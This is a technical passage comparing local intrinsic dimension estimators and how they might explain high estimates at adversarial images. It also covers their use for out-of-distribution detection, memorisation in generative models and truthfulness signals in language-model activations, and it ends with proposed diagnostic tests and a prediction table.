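The trace term adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own axis. At height h above the flat surface, the score points straight back to the surface and has length h/σ². The trace is −(D − m)/σ² at every height, so D plus the trace part is always m, and the whole excess h²/σ² comes from the squared length of the score.

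Separating the two terms could therefore distinguish some causes of a high estimate. Midway between two small, equal clusters, the pulls towards them cancel, so the score is zero and the excess comes entirely from the trace. Nearer to one cluster, the score is large again. These differences hold for an exact score, but a trained network might not reproduce them.

Kamkari and colleagues proved that the exact slope gives the right dimension for flat manifolds, and Leung and colleagues extended the proof to curved manifolds and to unions of manifolds with space between them. Both proofs require the input to lie on the manifold at a point with positive density, and both take the limit as σ goes to zero. They do not show what a trained model returns for an adversarial input.

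At noise level σ, the network is trained on inputs that typically lie σ√(D − m) from the manifold. For D = 784, m = 10 and σ = 0.01, this distance is 0.28. A perturbation of 1.64 perpendicular to the manifold, the average distance from an MNIST digit to the decision boundary in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, would put the input about six times as far away. The formula gives roughly 26,900 there, but the network would have to extrapolate from its training data. At σ = 0.1, the training inputs are typically 2.8 from the manifold, and the formula gives about 279 for the same perturbation. The network has then been trained on inputs at comparable distances, though not in the particular directions used in an attack.

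Clean images are also unusual inputs, because nearly all the training inputs at a given noise level contain that much noise. This may contribute to the instability that Kamkari and colleagues report at very low noise. They normally set the noise level σ at a "knee", where the estimate stops changing rapidly. This gave sensible average estimates with fully connected networks, about 130 for MNIST and 170 for FMNIST, a set of clothing images the same size as MNIST's. The method failed with the more capable U-Net architecture, so they had to set the noise level by hand. They acknowledge that the estimates for images depend strongly on the architecture.

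### How well the estimators agree on ordinary data

The average of 130 for MNIST is about twenty times the average that Amsaleg and colleagues found using neighbour distances. On the same data, Thordsen and Schubert report that most angle-based estimates are near 6 and most distance-based ones near 10 or 11. Kamkari and colleagues argue that estimators without a generative model underestimate the dimension of images, but nobody knows the true values. Estimators already differ this much on ordinary digits, so a difference between them at an adversarial digit is not by itself evidence of displacement from the data manifold.

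No single method was the most accurate in every test on artificial data. Kamkari and colleagues mixed samples with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space. The mean error was 1.3 for FLIPD, 8.5 for LIDL and 20.1 for local PCA. When they mixed 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space, local PCA's error fell to 0.01 and FLIPD's rose to 14.3. FLIPD still ranked the components correctly by dimension in both experiments.

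For the real images in SVHN, the rank correlation between estimated dimension and compressed PNG file size, a rough measure of visual complexity, was 0.876 for FLIPD and −0.008 for PCA. The rank correlation between the two estimators can therefore be at most about 0.48, so they often disagree about which of two ordinary images has the higher dimension.

A fairer comparison would measure how much each estimator's result changes between an ordinary image and its adversarial version. If an attack doubled the distance-based estimate but left the PCA estimate unchanged and lowered the ABID estimate, extra dimensions would be a poor explanation for the increase. The comparison would also need noisy images as controls.

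Noise could explain part of the disagreement on ordinary images. Suppose noise in both the input and the reference data separates every pair of points by a perpendicular distance equal to s, with m = 10 and D very large. The growth rate is then 20, the same as for clean data and a raised input. But ABID is 11.4 instead of 3.6, because the neighbours' perpendicular displacements are now independent, which makes their directions from the input less alike. Thordsen and Schubert saw this kind of difference on Gisette, a set of handwritten 4s and 9s with thousands of random features added. The distance-based estimates rose sharply, whereas most angle-based ones were about 4.

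### Unusual inputs that get low estimates

Some unusual inputs get lower estimates than ordinary ones. Most of the clear examples come from generative models, where the dimension is usually estimated relative to the distribution the model has learned rather than the training images.

A model trained on complicated images often assigns higher density to simpler images from another data set than to its own training data, yet never generates the simpler images. For example, a model trained on FMNIST clothing does this with MNIST digits. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain that density can be high in a region so thin that it contains almost no probability, and they propose using low LID to recognise such regions.

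Their illustration is a three-dimensional model with two widely separated components. The main component has spread σ in two directions and a much smaller spread ε in the third, so its dimension is effectively 2. The other has spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and contains a tiny share δ of the probability. The smaller component has a higher density at its centre than the main one does whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, its density is ten times higher, although it produces only one sample in a thousand.

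The detector accepts an image as ordinary only if both its density and its LID under the model are high. Neighbour distances could not be used to estimate that LID, because the model never generates samples near the unusual images. If the reference were the FMNIST training set instead, a digit would have no close neighbours and could easily get a high estimate. The same image can therefore have low LID under the model and a high estimate from the training set.

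Memorised images also have low LID. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) proposes that a model has memorised an image when its learned manifold has too few dimensions around that image. If the model can only reproduce one exact image, LID at that image is zero. If it copies the layout but varies some details, LID is higher but still less than it should be. The paper reports that LID estimates strongly predict memorisation on data and models ranging from two-dimensional artificial data to Stable Diffusion, a large image generator.

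Low LID can reflect the data rather than a fault of the model. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) separates cases where the model has fewer dimensions than the true distribution from cases where the real images themselves vary little, and does not count the second kind as undesirable memorisation. Telling them apart requires both the model's LID and the true LID, which is usually unknown.

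Near-duplicates also lower estimates based on neighbour distances. An adversarial image's original would have this effect if it counted as a neighbour. Tempczyk and colleagues included a cluster of identical points in a two-dimensional data set, and most estimators did not converge there. After they added a tiny amount of noise, almost all gave about 2, the dimension of the noise. LIDL could still give the correct value of zero because they could set σ well above that noise.

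Too much smoothing can make ordinary images look zero-dimensional. At the centre of a normal distribution, a direction in which the data have standard deviation τ contributes τ²/(τ² + σ²) to the estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This contribution is 0.5 when τ equals σ and about 0.01 when τ is a tenth of σ. With σ above 0.1 on FMNIST, Tempczyk and colleagues found that a whole cluster of dark clothes got estimates near zero. Dark images vary little in brightness, so the noise was probably much larger than their real variation.

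Results from language models are closer to the usual pattern. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) measured LID in a model's activations and found lower values for correct answers than for untruthful ones. Such an estimate compares an activation with other activations of the same model, not with a separate model of the data. Human answers had lower values than untruthful model answers at every position in the text, with a sharp drop near the end. Across layers, LID rose and then gradually fell, and its ability to detect false answers followed a similar curve one or two layers later.

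The paper suggests that a false continuation raises LID because it mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the model's own, more complex distribution. The crossing-planes example showed that mixing distributions is not enough to raise the growth rate, so this explanation works only if the mixture has more local directions or a different spacing. Whether or not the explanation is right, the measurements show that LID carries some information about truth, but false answers could also have higher estimates because their activations are farther from the others.

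*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that, in eleven language models whose activations have at least 768 dimensions, the difference between correct and incorrect answers occupies a subspace of only two to eight. Comparing an activation with the average for each class was enough to detect errors. This result does not contradict the other one, because it measures the span of a whole set of answers rather than LID at one answer. It does suggest that comparing distances to the two averages would be a sensible baseline for any LID-based truth detector.

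### Tests that could separate the explanations

Changing σ tests a smoothing estimate without requiring more data. Halving σ divides the excess over m by four in a smooth valley of the density, where the excess is proportional to σ², but multiplies it by four above a manifold, where the excess is h²/σ². Real dimensions should give about the same estimate at both noise levels. For a neighbour-distance estimate, reducing k is largely equivalent to adding data, so passing one test should not count as independent confirmation of the other.

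Another test is to project the input onto the manifold and estimate again. Above a flat surface, moving the input by σ² times the exact score takes it to the nearest point, where the growth rate falls from 20 to 10. A diffusion model could approximate this step. Stutz and colleagues' FONTS images would allow a cleaner test, since the manifold is known and the search for the closest point usually finds the original image. If off-manifold distance explains the high estimate in pixel space, the projected image's estimate should be about the same as the original's.

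If we take the manifold to cross a gap in the data, projecting an input in that gap onto the manifold doesn't change the estimate. If we instead project the input onto the nearest occupied region, the estimate should fall to about $m$, because the probability within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$ even at the edge of evenly spread data.

It may also help to check whether the neighbours surround the input. Huntsman defines neighbourhoods by growing a ball until the input is no longer among certain extreme points of the data inside the ball. An input above a flat surface is always outside the smallest convex shape containing its neighbours, whereas an input between two clusters can be inside it. But an ordinary input at the centre of a 10-dimensional neighbourhood is also outside that shape half of the time with 20 neighbours, by a classical result on random directions. With 100 neighbours this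 almost never happens for clean data, but noise in hundreds of pixels would again put ordinary inputs outside.

Computing ABID at the softmax layer, from the same neighbours that Ma and colleagues used, could test whether a high estimate reflects extra dimensions. If an adversarial output lies halfway between two tight class clusters and all 20 neighbours come from those classes, the distance-based estimate can be around 100, but ABID is 1 because the directions to the neighbours all lie along the same line. If 18 neighbours come from those classes and 2 from others, ABID is about 1.2. Extra dimensions among the neighbours would instead raise ABID above its value for ordinary images.

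A brief search found no published study that ran this set of tests on adversarial examples, although one may exist. Kamkari and colleagues mention adversarial detection only as a possible use of FLIPD. The table therefore gives predictions, not experimental results. Each row assumes a manifold of dimension m, little noise and a single cause, but real inputs may have several causes.

| Cause of the high estimate | More data | Smaller k (or smaller σ) | Projection onto the manifold | Change of estimator |
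|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dimensions at the input | Settles at the higher dimension, often from below | About the same, but noisier for small k | No change, because the input is already on it | Distances, smoothing, angles and PCA all rise, given enough neighbours |
| Position off the manifold | Keeps rising | Rises | Falls to about m | Distances and smoothing stay high; PCA gives m; ABID gives at most m + 1 and falls towards 1 |
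| Smooth valley in the density | Falls towards m | Falls towards m | No change | Smoothing also gives a raised estimate; PCA gives about m; ABID gives about m, or less if most neighbours are on one side |
| Gap in the data | Keeps rising | Rises | No change if the manifold crosses the gap; falls to about m at the nearest occupied region | Distances and smoothing stay high; PCA and ABID give m or less |
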